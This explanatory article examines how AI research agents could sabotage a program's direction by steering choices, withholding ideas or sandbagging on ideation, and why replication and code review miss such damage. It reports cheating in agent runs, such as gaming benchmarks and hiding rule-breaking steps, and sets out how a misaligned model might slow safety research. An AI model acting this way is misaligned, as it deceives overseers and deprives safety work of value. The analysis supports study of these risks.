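# Sabotage of research direction and priorities by AI systems

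## How research programs choose what to work on, and what AI systems now do in them

Sabotage of research direction means deliberately making a research program work on less valuable questions or approaches than it otherwise would. The program then achieves less than it could have, even if every experiment runs correctly and every paper is accurate. This matters now because AI systems do a large part of the research at the companies that build them, including research on making AI safe.

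### How a program arrives at an agenda

A program's agenda is the set of questions it works on and the share of effort each one receives. Most programs set their agenda over time. People propose ideas and rank them, whoever controls the budget assigns staff and computing power to those near the top, and someone eventually decides to stop work on them. In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI tried to list the tasks that make up work at a leading AI company. The list has over sixty entries in six categories. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) applies it to OpenAI's own work and gives the first category as "Decide", which covers what to work on, what to continue, and where to allocate resources.

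Choosing what to work on takes little time compared with doing the work. The AI researchers whom Epoch AI interviewed in 2024 described their work as a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result, in which hypotheses came quickly and implementation took much longer. A decision made in an afternoon can therefore commit a team to weeks of building, and a small influence on that decision can greatly change how the team spends those weeks.

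One small AI safety project illustrates the stages. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) looked for ways to train bad behaviour out of small language models. They gave most of the work to research agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step research tasks such as proposing, running and interpreting experiments. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 model.

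Chen and colleagues, rather than an AI system, chose the problems to study. They picked ten widely studied failures that a deployed model could plausibly show, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, they also picked three to five benchmarks (standard tests) to score any proposed fix.

From there the agents took over the choice of approach. Four of them surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel on a given failure, and in each round an agent read the survey and a leaderboard of earlier attempts, searched the web, ranked a few candidate methods, wrote up its favourite as a short paper and trained the model with it. A separate program scored the result. On each benchmark the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

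(score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

Here the baseline is the untrained model's score and the optimum is a perfect one. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which drops to zero if even one benchmark fails to improve. If an agent backed a poor method, that method would rank low on the leaderboard. But methods get a score only if an agent tries them, so a candidate that the agent ranked third and dropped has no score.

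Two automated monitors screened proposals before training. One checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using benchmark data or copying the behaviour of a stronger model. The other rejected any method whose code differed materially from its write-up. Neither was designed to check whether the agent had put its best candidate first.

Allocation was simple in this project because Chen and colleagues fixed it in advance, at five agents per failure and about thirty minutes on one high-end chip per method. Larger organisations have to divide a shared pool of resources, and when one line of work gives some up, another usually takes them. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted where its researchers could run Astra, its most capable model at the time. OpenAI reported that over the following week, the computing power going to Astra-class models in one type of training fell by 59.2%, while other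 models took up about 85% of what Astra had lost. Someone monitoring only total computing use would have noticed very little change.

The stopping rule was also fixed. Agents stopped after 48 hours, or earlier if scores levelled off. Before then, an agent could switch approaches whenever it judged another more promising.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether human direction would have helped. They collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, covering seven of the ten failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. This comparison favors the agents, as the paper acknowledges, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. In a second comparison, more relevant to agenda setting, agents started from a human idea in 30 runs and chose their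 own starting point in another 30. The human ideas brought no improvement. Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. They estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid people.

Given those numbers, many programs will understandably let AI agents choose the approach. But the finding covers only problems where a benchmark can show whether a fix works, and people had already selected both the problems and the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues contrast these with alignment problems that are hard to supervise, where flawed human judgement can let an agent's errors through.

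### Misalignment, sabotage and sandbagging

A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Saying that such a model "wants" an outcome means that its behaviour tends toward that outcome and adjusts when something stands in the way, whether or not the model has inner experience.

Sabotage is deliberate damage to work that an AI system is supposed to be helping with. It can target results, by making a particular finding false or misleading, or direction, by worsening the research agenda while leaving the findings alone. Sandbagging is deliberately performing below one's ability, for example by offering worse ideas than one could. Both require intent, so an agent that proposes dull experiments because it has nothing better is merely weak. Better training would probably help that agent, whereas a sandbagging agent is holding back ability it already has.

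AI companies have used the word "sabotage" for actions tied to severe outcomes. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, quotes Anthropic's concern as "autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes". Anthropic judged that risk very low but not negligible for the two Claude models it considered. A worse research agenda would fit this description only if the missing research later turned out to matter a great deal, which is at least conceivable for safety research.

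A misaligned model would have a reason to slow safety research if it had an aim that persisted across tasks and that its developers would remove if they knew of it. Safety research is the activity most likely to expose such an aim. Better tests might reveal it, better training methods might erase it, and better monitoring would leave the model less room to act on it in the meantime. A delay in any of these helps the model or later models with the same aim. Open refusal would reveal its opposition to the research, and a check might catch fabricated data, so the cautious option is for the model to help a little less well than it could.

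This argument is weakest in its starting assumption that the model has a lasting aim, since plenty of known misbehaviour involves none. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 agent runs and found cheating in 2.4% of them. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, some built training data to imitate the test, and some hid a step that broke the rules. An agent that cheats like this is trying to get a high score now. It has no evident reason to slow the research down, and if anything it has a reason to make progress look faster than it is. Strategic sabotage of research direction requires a model that pursues longer-term aims and understands what the research is for and what would follow if it succeeded.

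### What AI systems do in research as of late 2026

The most widely quoted figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. In August, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic took the term from a scale that Epoch AI devised for rating individual tasks:

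| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 0 | The AI system contributes nothing |
| 1 | It helps now and then with lookups or brainstorming, and the way of working stays the same |
| 2 (assists) | It speeds up parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3 (collaborates) | It does large pieces under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
| 4 (leads) | It completes most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects and approves |
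| 5 (autonomous) | It does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

"Leads" is a slightly misleading word for level 4, because the leader of a project usually decides its direction, and at level 4 a person still supplies the request and approves the result. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that a level 5 system would identify a problem itself, determine what work it required, and then develop, test and deploy a solution. Anthropic said it had not reached level 5 in any of the work it measured. More than 90% of that work was at level 3 or above.

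Anthropic calculated these figures about its own work from internal records, including Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that the field has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk. Epoch AI calls its own ratings on the scale quite subjective. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is large enough to be credible even if the ratings are quite subjective, but the exact level is less reliable. The percentage also doesn't show whether Claude leads mainly in writing code or also in deciding what code to write.

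Anthropic also published rough figures for how much of its computing power goes to safety work. In a sample week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the portion used for AI-driven research. In *AI is now building AI*, Raj relays the company's caution that safety research can take a lot of time without needing as much computing power as training a leading model. Even so, because safety's share was larger in AI-driven research, safety research would be more exposed than its overall share suggests if the AI systems driving that research worked against the company's agenda.

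In a September 2026 statement, OpenAI said that humans continue to choose its research priorities and the ideas and findings worth following up, and that they also make the decisions about expanding, halting or releasing a system. It also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that people direct and that can complete clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still involved at least one human intervention. This figure comes from OpenAI's own measurements, which the company calls preliminary.

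When OpenAI sorted its agents' output into Epoch AI's categories, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text. This supports the claim about priorities less than it seems to, because a ranking of ten proposals fits on a page, while the code for one experiment can run to thousands of lines. Planning would be a small fraction of the text even if people followed the agents' rankings every time.

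Agents may also affect the information people use to set priorities. The list includes categories for analysing experiments and communicating findings, and OpenAI reports that agent use grew in every category between January and August. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. People who set priorities in such an organisation probably rely partly on analyses that agents ran and summaries that agents wrote, so they can make the final decision and still depend on agents to understand their options.

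Some evidence suggests that models have become good at small decisions about research direction. According to gentic.news's summary of Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the best model chose a better next step in a research session than the human did 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. People were still better at two parts of agenda setting, choosing which problems matter and recognising when an approach is a dead end. That gap may have narrowed since, given the current pace of progress.

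METR published two outside reviews of Anthropic on the same day in November 2026. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access but kept the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to the main estimate, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI systems probably account for most of the speed-up. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already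 crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

A speed-up figure measures how fast a research program moves, and a program can move quickly on a poor agenda. In late 2026, both companies say that people make the final decisions on priorities, but AI systems do much of the work before and after those decisions. The remaining questions are how anyone would know if such a system made the agenda worse, and how large the loss could be.

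## Sabotage of direction compared with sabotage of results

Anyone who repeats an experiment has a chance of discovering that an AI system faked the result. Repeating experiments may not reveal that a system has made a research agenda worse, because none of the experiments may be faulty. Researchers therefore need to know which kind of damage they face before they can choose their checks.

### Steering, withholding and sandbagging on ideation

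Suppose a safety team wants to detect when a language model is lying. The team knows of two approaches: reading the model's internal activity while it answers, or asking it follow-up questions to check whether its answers are consistent. The team asks a research agent for help, and the agent could damage the research agenda in three ways.

Steering means influencing the choice among known options so that effort goes to worse ones. For example, the agent might judge the approach based on internal activity more promising but still recommend the one based on follow-up questions.

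Withholding means having a promising idea and not stating it. For example, partway through the task the agent might work out a third approach that is better than the other two, and then leave it out of its answer.

Sandbagging on ideation means deliberately underperforming when asked for ideas. If a team asks for twenty new approaches, the agent might supply twenty plausible but mediocre ones without trying to find a good one.

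Steering differs from withholding in that people already know of the option. If the agent drops a familiar approach from a shortlist, someone on the team may ask why, but nobody will ask about an approach they have never heard of. An agent that withholds has already found a good idea, whereas one that sandbags on ideation never looked for one. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a withheld idea may appear in that reasoning, but sandbagging leaves no idea to find. One agent could do all of these things in a single conversation.

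Any of them can lead a team into a dead end, meaning a line of work with a much lower expected value than an available alternative, judged on the evidence the team had when it chose. Later evidence doesn't count, because good bets often fail. A team that picks the most promising approach and has no results after three months has been unlucky, and its failure doesn't mean that anyone misdirected it.

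### Anthropic's list of sandbagging behaviours

Anthropic already treats something close to this as a threat. The first sabotage pathway in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, is "diffuse sandbagging" on safety research. A model that people rely on heavily would sandbag, in many small ways, on tasks where doing well could lead to its own disempowerment. Anthropic lists six things such a model might do more often than its general ability would lead one to expect. They damage different things:

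| Behaviour on Anthropic's list | What it damages |
|---|---|
| Reporting fake data | Results |
| Offering false conclusions where the model's judgement carries weight | Results, or direction if the question was what to do next |
| Writing buggy code | Results if the bug changes a finding, otherwise pace |
| Writing needlessly inefficient code | Pace |
| Spending needlessly long on experiments | Pace |
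| Proposing and exploring unpromising paths | Direction |

When sabotage damages the pace of research, researchers still get a true answer to the question they meant to ask, but later. This can turn into damage to direction, since people may give up on a line of work that seems to be going slowly.

Anthropic lists all six under one heading, so "proposing and exploring unpromising paths" appears beside buggy code and fake data. In April, it repeated the list almost word for word for a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and added that low-level sandbagging may look like innocent error.

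There is a case for grouping sabotage of direction with inefficient code, since both are simple to carry out and Anthropic expects the model to need a great many instances before the harm becomes catastrophic. That expectation seems right for inefficient code but less clearly right for direction, where a single recommendation can commit a team to weeks of work. Anthropic's second pathway, targeted sabotage, covers rare actions, but its examples are damaging bugs and tampered experiments, and it concentrates on actions that would look fairly clearly misaligned to anyone who saw them. One bad recommendation on an important choice is rare, easy to make and looks unremarkable, so it fits neither pathway well. Anthropic's best answer is probably that it tries not to rely too heavily on any one line of research, which limits the harm one bad choice can do.

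The safeguards also suit results better than direction. In April, Anthropic pointed to human review of work products, validation of important results, code review and automated bug detection, all of which check work that somebody has already done. In estimating the possible damage, Anthropic expects that selective sandbagging would be unlikely to more than quadruple the time it takes to implement a specific experiment or safeguard. That figure doesn't measure the loss if the team should have been running a different experiment. Anthropic acknowledges part of this problem, since it expects monitoring to be less effective when a model suggests hypotheses or interprets results.

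### The replication argument

Researchers usually guard against bad findings by replication: someone repeats the work and sees whether the same result comes out. The argument that replication cannot protect an agenda has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Replication tests a claim that someone has stated.
2. Sabotage of direction need not put any false claim into the research record.
3. What a program achieves depends on which questions it answers, as well as on whether its answers are right.
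4. So every result can replicate while the program fails.

The third premise is hard to dispute, because a team can answer an unimportant question flawlessly. The second needs more care, because much sabotage of direction does involve a falsehood. An agent that recommends the approach it judges worse is asserting something it doesn't believe, and "these are my twenty best ideas" is false if the agent withheld better ones. But these falsehoods concern the agent's own judgement or effort, or the worth of work that nobody has done, and the program's experiments don't test any of those. To test the recommendation directly, the team would have to pursue both approaches and compare them, which is the work that choosing one was meant to avoid. Some withholding involves no falsehood at all, as when an agent answers a narrow question correctly and doesn't mention a better one.

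A second team could replicate the choice of research direction, rather than the result, by drawing up its own agenda from the same information. This is a useful check, but it works differently from ordinary replication. Disagreement between the teams doesn't show which agenda is right, and their agreement may not mean much if both relied on the same model.

The limit applies to other checks that look for false claims in finished work. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) proposes having AI systems debate whether a research paper contains anything untrue. It acknowledges that the debate might miss a poor choice of framing or claims that are true but subtly misleading.

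The conclusion is only that a program could fail in this way. The likelihood depends on the models, on how people use their advice, and on how often sabotage of direction leaves behind a testable claim, which it does in several realistic cases.

### Cases near the boundary

An agent can try to change the direction of research by reporting that an approach failed when it actually worked, or when the agent never ran the experiment. Because the agent has made a false statement about an experiment, replication can catch it. The same is true of targeted sabotage as Anthropic describes it, in which the model reverses the outcomes of a few experiments to lead research astray. But someone has to do the checking. Anthropic says it subjects findings to more lines of investigation as it relies on them more. That is sensible, but a reported failure will tend to get little scrutiny because nobody builds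 on it. If the agent never ran the experiment, checking the computing logs may reveal the lie with less work than a replication.

A slanted literature summary is different because every sentence in it can be accurate. An agent might survey forty papers on lie detection, describe one approach's disappointing results in detail and barely mention its successes. Repeating the cited experiments wouldn't reveal the slant, since they may all be sound. A second reader who searched the literature independently could find the neglected papers and expose it. This check is worth the effort when many later choices rest on one survey, as they did in Chen and colleagues' project, where agents read a shared survey before ranking their candidate methods.

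A forecast of a project's success is a claim, but a single outcome rarely shows whether it was reasonable. If an agent gives a project a 20% chance and the project succeeds, the forecast may still have been reasonable, since one in five such projects should succeed. Only a long series of forecasts can reveal a bias, and forecasts can be checked only for projects that somebody carried out. Suppose a team funds every project with a forecast above 30%, and an agent gives 20% to ten projects that it correctly believes have a 60% chance. The team drops all ten and loses about six successes. If the agent is honest about everything else, its record on the funded projects looks good. The team can detect the bias only if it sometimes runs projects that the agent rated below 30%.

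The case closest to the line between sabotage of direction and sabotage of results is an experiment too small to reliably detect the effect being tested. Suppose a new training method raises models' honesty scores by 0.3 standard deviations, and an agent tests it on twenty models, with another twenty for comparison. A standard two-sided significance test at the 5% level would detect that effect only about 15% of the time, so the agent will probably find no significant effect and can truthfully report that. Someone who repeats the experiment at the same size will also find no significant effect about 85% of the time, so replication tends to strengthen the wrong impression. With about 175 models in each group, the test would detect the effect about 80% of the time. Repeating the work therefore helps only if the second researcher improves the design, though a quick calculation of the experiment's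 sensitivity would have revealed the weakness without any new runs. If the agent instead writes that the method doesn't work, it has stated a false finding, which is sabotage of results.

### Poor judgement, easy questions and open refusal

A recommendation is sabotage when the agent deliberately recommends an approach other than the one it judges best. An agent that recommends a worse approach because it mistakenly believes it is better has shown poor judgement. People usually see only the recommendation, which could come from a weak model or from one that is withholding its real judgement.

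A preference for easily measured questions is harder to classify. AI companies train models partly on tasks that a computer can check, such as coding problems with tests. Anthropic thinks this creates pressure against sandbagging on such tasks, and that the effect likely carries over somewhat to experimental safety research. The same training might also incline a model toward questions with clear scores. Such a model would neglect vaguer questions, such as whether a system's values would hold up in situations that nobody has tried, and this would harm the research agenda much as deliberate neglect would.

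A misaligned model would have most reason to damage safety research, but greater losses there may not be a sign of sabotage. An innocent preference for measurable questions should affect all kinds of research, and it would probably affect safety research more because many safety questions are unusually hard to measure. Similarly, Anthropic reports that it isn't confident it could detect sandbagging just by noticing worse performance in some research areas, because the areas differ so much in difficulty and infrastructure.

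Open refusal is deliberate and can set a program back, but people know about it. If an agent says it won't work on lie detection, the team can use another model, do the work itself or ask for a reason. The team can also respond to an agent that openly and sincerely argues for an agenda its users dislike. A sabotaged team, however, believes it is getting the agent's best effort and plans accordingly. An agent that openly declines one request is not excused for doing deliberately poor work on others.

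### Whether intent matters

Once a team has made a bad choice, the harm from that choice does not depend on the agent's intent. A team that spends six months on the worse of two approaches loses just as much whether the agent misled it or misjudged the options.

Over many choices, intent can matter a great deal, because a saboteur can target the most valuable ideas. Suppose a team has ten ideas, one worth 100 and nine worth 10 each, and an agent causes it to overlook one. The average loss is 19 if the agent carelessly omits an idea at random, but 100 if it knows which idea is most valuable and deliberately omits it. The example is somewhat generous to honest agents, since honest biases, such as a preference for measurable questions, don't cause random omissions either.

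The remedy for poor research direction depends on whether it is deliberate. An agent with poor judgement should do better if the team tells it more about what would be valuable, but a saboteur can use the same information to choose which ideas to withhold. Asking another copy of the model for a second opinion averages out random error but doesn't correct for an aim that both copies share. A team that finds one deliberate omission also has reason to doubt the model's other work, including work that looked good.

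Anthropic's wording has shifted on this point. The definition of sabotage risk that METR (2025) quotes required the autonomous actions to be "misaligned". The definition that METR (2026) quotes from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 omits that word. The February risk report explicitly includes a model that alters the results of safety research "inadvertently". By August, the company's threat model excluded honest mistakes, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026).

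The August report, as thezvi quotes it, defines misalignment by the computation behind an output. Roughly, a computation is misaligned if it could influence what the model produces and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has set for the model. Under this definition, a list of dull ideas could come from a misaligned computation, while an identical list could come from an ordinary lack of inspiration. The definition fits the ordinary idea of intent fairly well, but to apply it, researchers would need to see inside the model, which they may not be able to do.

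thezvi agrees that people would probably catch conscious sandbagging over time, but not sandbagging that comes from a lack of motivation, which thezvi thinks already exists to some degree. A half-hearted model isn't strictly sandbagging if it isn't doing badly on purpose, but the program still goes without the ideas the model could have produced. An estimate of the total loss should probably include those ideas, even if the people deciding what to do about the model treat half-heartedness and sabotage as separate problems.

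### What existing definitions cover

Most definitions of research sabotage centre on falsity. Buhl and colleagues, for example, sketch a safety case based on debate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Here the setting is an AI company where an agent works in a sealed-off datacentre for perhaps twelve hours, does what would take people one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. They define research sabotage in this setting as "producing false research papers", and their examples are faked data, misleading experimental set-ups, false claims and bugged code.

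That definition is reasonable for an agent whose developers choose its questions. But the same proposal includes a second copy of the model, which helps the developers brainstorm and prioritise research directions and has much more opportunity to steer the research. Buhl and colleagues leave this second copy to a separate argument that they don't develop, although they say the argument should address misleading advice.

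Buhl and colleagues' method may also be harder to apply to advice about direction. They would train the model by having two copies debate and rewarding the winner, and they note that research taste and plans may be hard to defend by deductive argument. Showing in a debate that a paper contains an error is probably easier than showing that a different paper would have been worth more. However, the debates would also cover whether each step is the right next action for answering the question, which could expose a wasteful approach within a project.

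*Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues, April 2026) divides strategic misbehaviour by AI models into seven categories and twenty subcategories. Its "Strategic Research Sabotage" category covers manipulating results, selectively omitting findings and corrupting methods of analysis, but has no subcategory for sabotage of direction. Selective omission comes closest, because the model never lies outright. However, that entry is about omitting findings, failure modes and caveats, so it fits a slanted summary much better than an idea the model never mentions. The entry on corrupting analysis includes proposing evaluation criteria that are insensitive to important risks, which is close to the case of the experiment that is too small.

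Some steering fits elsewhere in the taxonomy, under influence operations, where Kumarage and colleagues list "information control", in which a model shapes people's decisions by selecting and emphasising information. Their two sandbagging entries cover behaviour during tests and evaluations, so a model that deliberately offers weak ideas in an ordinary planning session falls outside both. They don't claim the taxonomy is complete, and they designed it so that other researchers could add to it.

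In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) told their auditors that sabotage meant deliberately causing an incorrect main result and that the choice of research question did not count as sabotage.

These definitions probably focus mostly on false results because those are easier to score. An experimenter can often establish the right answer to a question and grade an agent's answer against it. Grading a research agenda would require some agreement about what the program should have studied, and good researchers disagree about that even when everyone is honest.

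Anthropic's February definition is broader than the others because it includes tampering with an organisation's decision-making as well as its systems, so it could cover sabotage of direction. But the example Anthropic gives is altering the results of safety research. Discussing the August report, thezvi points out that Anthropic's finding of low expected harm from known misalignment also leaves out opportunity cost, here the value of what people could have done with better-aligned models.

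## What a missed opportunity costs

Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative someone gives up by spending effort on something else. If a safety team has six months to pursue one of two ways of detecting lies, the opportunity cost of choosing one is what the team would have gained from the other. Sabotage of research direction raises this opportunity cost without the team noticing. The damage is hard to estimate because nobody observes an opportunity cost, even when everyone is honest.

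### Why nobody observes it

In *Cost and Choice*, the economist James Buchanan (1969) illustrated the problem with the reader's decision to start his book. Someone who reads the preface can judge its worth but can't find out what they would have gained by doing something else, while someone who skips it never learns what it would have been worth. An observer could multiply the reading time by the reader's hourly earnings, but that would only give the value of the time in wages, not the value of what the reader gave up.

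A research program's records can show how many months and how much computing power a dead end took, but not what the neglected approach would have produced, because nobody tried it. Trying it later helps a little, but the result may come too late for the work that needed it.

Chapter 3 of *Cost and Choice* separates three things that people call cost. Choice-influencing cost is the chooser's estimate, when choosing, of what the rejected alternative would have brought. Choice-influenced cost is the loss that follows from the choice, which may fall on other people. Objective cost is the market value of what the same resources could have produced.

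An agent that steers a team by talking down the better approach lowers the choice-influencing cost, because the team thinks it is giving up very little. Withholding an idea removes this cost altogether. Buchanan holds that the cost exists only in the decision-maker's mind, and a team can't have in mind an idea it has never heard of. The choice-influenced cost remains just as large, and in safety research much of it may fall on people outside the team.

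A measure of the damage therefore can't rely on what the team believed it was giving up. A better measure is:

loss = E[V(alternative agenda)] − E[V(agenda followed)]

Here V is the value of what the program achieves under an agenda, and E is the expected value, the average over possible outcomes weighted by probability. The probabilities should reflect the evidence available when the program chose its agenda, including anything the agent knew and didn't say. If they reflected only what the team knew, a withheld idea would again add nothing to the loss. As with dead ends, later evidence doesn't count. If an agent steers a team from an approach with an expected value of 50 to one with an expected value of 20, and the second approach happens to return 80, the loss is still 30.

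Research value has no natural unit, so numbers like these are only useful for comparing one agenda with another. For safety research, a more concrete unit might be how many months sooner a working safeguard arrives.

### Harm done and gain forgone

The formula doesn't specify which alternative agenda to use. In Econlib's *musings on opportunity cost*, the economist James Broughel argues that the textbook phrase "best alternative" is misleading. He defines the cost of an action as the difference between its result and what would have happened otherwise. If an action cuts a factory's output from 100 widgets to 95, it costs five widgets, even if some ideal arrangement could have produced 1,000. Broughel also rejects Buchanan's claim that cost is subjective. When a reader objected that nobody can know what they would otherwise have done, he replied that the answer exists even though it may be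 hard to work out.

Broughel's test gives two answers here because there are two actions to assess, the program's decision to use the agent and the agent's sabotage. If the program hadn't used the agent, it would have achieved the no-model baseline. If the agent hadn't sabotaged the work, the program would have achieved the honest-model baseline, which is what it would have achieved with an equally able AI system that did its best. A loss against the no-model baseline is harm done, and a loss against the honest-model baseline is gain forgone.

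In a hypothetical example, a safety team completes five projects a year on its own and twelve with an AI agent that writes the code and runs the experiments. An honest agent also helps the team find better questions, while a sabotaging agent leads it to worse ones.

| | Projects a year | Average value | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| Honest model | 12 | 15 | 180 |
| Sabotaging model | 12 | 7 | 84 |

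With the sabotaging model, the team achieves 68% more value than it did alone, so it has suffered no harm against the no-model baseline. But it has also missed out on 96 units of value, more than it achieved. The team would do worse than with no model only if the average value of its projects fell below about 4.2.

People will tend to compare their progress with what it would be without an agent, since many of them remember working that way and none has seen what an honest agent would achieve. That is the right comparison for deciding whether to keep the agent if the only alternative is to work without one. But a program that dropped one agent in 2026 would probably use another, so the realistic comparison is with the replacement. For deciding how much to spend on checking or improving the agent, the gain forgone by not having an honest one matters more. In the illustration, a fix that made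 the agent honest would be worth up to 96 units a year.

The missed gain also matters if safety research has to keep up with research that makes AI systems more capable. Suppose AI agents double the pace of capabilities research but, because of sabotage, speed up safety research by only a fifth. Safety research is then faster than before, but it has less time to solve each problem before more capable systems arrive.

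The honest-model baseline has to keep everything else about the program the same, including its flaws. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) had one agent run about a hundred experiments over ten weeks to improve the design of an image-recognition model. The agent mostly proposed incremental changes. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of this caution to a rule they had written, which told the agent to keep a change only if it beat the current best design. An honest agent under the same rule would probably pass over many bold ideas, so losing those ideas shouldn't count as sabotage.

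### How much the best ideas matter

An agent that withholds one idea in a hundred might do almost no damage or might ruin the program, depending on how much the ideas vary in value and whether the agent can tell which ones are best. The illustrative calculations below assume that it can.

Suppose first that idea values follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, so the chance that an idea's value exceeds x is e^(−x). The best 1% of ideas are those with values above ln(100), or about 4.6. Ideas above any threshold exceed it by 1 on average, so the best 1% average about 5.6 and account for about 1% × 5.6 = 5.6% of total value.

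A Pareto distribution has a heavier tail. The chance that an idea's value exceeds x is (m/x)^a, where m is the smallest possible value, and values are more unequal when a is smaller. If a is greater than 1, the ideas above any threshold average a/(a − 1) times the threshold, and the best fraction p of ideas hold a share p^(1−1/a) of total value. The best 1% therefore hold about 22% of the value at a = 1.5 and 53% at a = 1.16. At a = 1.16, the best fifth hold about four-fifths, which is the 80/20 rule.

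Another common choice is the lognormal distribution, in which the natural logarithm of an idea's value follows a bell curve. The standard deviation of that curve, σ, determines how unequal the values are.

| Distribution of idea values | Share held by best 1% | Share held by best 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 5.6% | 33% |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 9% | 39% |
| Lognormal, σ = 1.5 | 20% | 59% |
| Pareto, a = 1.5 | 22% | 46% |
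| Pareto, a = 1.16 | 53% | 73% |

In these examples, dropping the best 1% of ideas would reduce the program's total value by 5.6% to 53%, compared with an average of 1% for dropping the same number at random.

These shares assume that the program would otherwise have pursued every idea, which few programs can do. If a program can pursue only 20 of 1,000 ideas and the agent withholds the best ten, it will pursue the ideas ranked 11th to 30th. Compared with pursuing the true top 20, it loses about 19% of the value if the values of ideas are exponentially distributed, 65% if they follow a Pareto distribution with a = 1.5, and 85% if a = 1.16. The replacements make up for some of the loss, but under a heavy tail they are worth much less than the ideas they replace.

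### Which distribution is realistic

Researchers have measured the distribution of citations more thoroughly than that of any other research outcome. Brzezinski (2014), in *Power laws in citation distributions*, examined 2.2 million highly cited articles in 27 fields. The data ruled out an exponential tail in most fields and a power law (the Pareto shape) in 13. A lognormal fitted better in most of those 13, and in nearly all of the other 14 Brzezinski couldn't clearly distinguish the two. *Distributions for cited articles from individual subjects and years* (2015) also favours a lognormal, or a modified "hooked" power law, over a pure power law.

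Physics may be an exception. Golosovsky and Solomon (2012), in *Runaway Events Dominate the Heavy Tail of Citation Distributions*, found that a power law fitted the citation counts of 418,438 physics papers better than a lognormal did, and that the most cited papers had even more citations than the power law predicted. Brzezinski also found the pure power law to be the best model in only one field, physics and astronomy.

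Where Brzezinski found a power law plausible, the exponents ran from 3.24 to 4.69. These describe how quickly the density of papers falls, so the corresponding values of a are one lower, about 2.2 to 3.7. These values can't be used directly in the share formula, because the power law usually covered less than 1% of a field's papers. Brzezinski also cites a more useful direct count from earlier work, in which about 2% of papers received about 13.5% of a field's citations. The top 2% would hold about 10% under an exponential distribution, 15% under a lognormal with σ = 1 and 27% under a Pareto with a = 1.5. Citations across whole fields therefore look moderately unequal.

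Citations are more unequally distributed within the work of some leading scientists. *Gini coefficient of scientists and universities* (Frahm and Shepelyansky, 2026) found that, on average, the top 1% of a Nobel laureate's articles received 30% of the laureate's citations and the top 10% received 71%. The sample of 15 laureates is unusual because they are known for one or two famous discoveries.

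Financial returns from inventions are distributed less equally than citations to patents. In *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, Scherer and Harhoff (2000) found that the top 10% of inventions took between 48% and 93% of the returns across eight data sets. In an exponential distribution, the top 10% would take 33%. Ariel Pakes's 1986 estimates of patent values, reported in *Apportioning Value in Patent Portfolio License and Sale Agreements*, give the top 10% about 69% of the value in France, 56% in the United Kingdom and 47% in Germany.

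Silverberg and Verspagen (2004), in *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, thought that patent data resembled a lognormal overall but had a heavier tail. They estimated that the tail exponent *a* was between 3 and 5 for patent citations but only about 0.7 for financial returns. When *a* is below 1, the distribution has no finite average and the share formula no longer applies. One or two patents could then be worth more than all the others in a collection combined, and a larger collection would probably contain an even more valuable one.

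Neither citation counts nor patent revenue measures the value of research very well. Papers that already have many citations tend to attract more, so citation counts may exaggerate differences in quality. Patent revenue leaves out benefits that the owner can't charge for, which would include most of the benefit of safety research.

Evidence from AI research itself is thinner but points toward high inequality. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why training language models became so much more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They attribute 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes. One was the switch from an older type of neural network to the transformer, the design behind most current language models. The other was a better division of computing power between making models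 larger and giving them more training data. The 88% figure is rough because they extrapolated from very small models.

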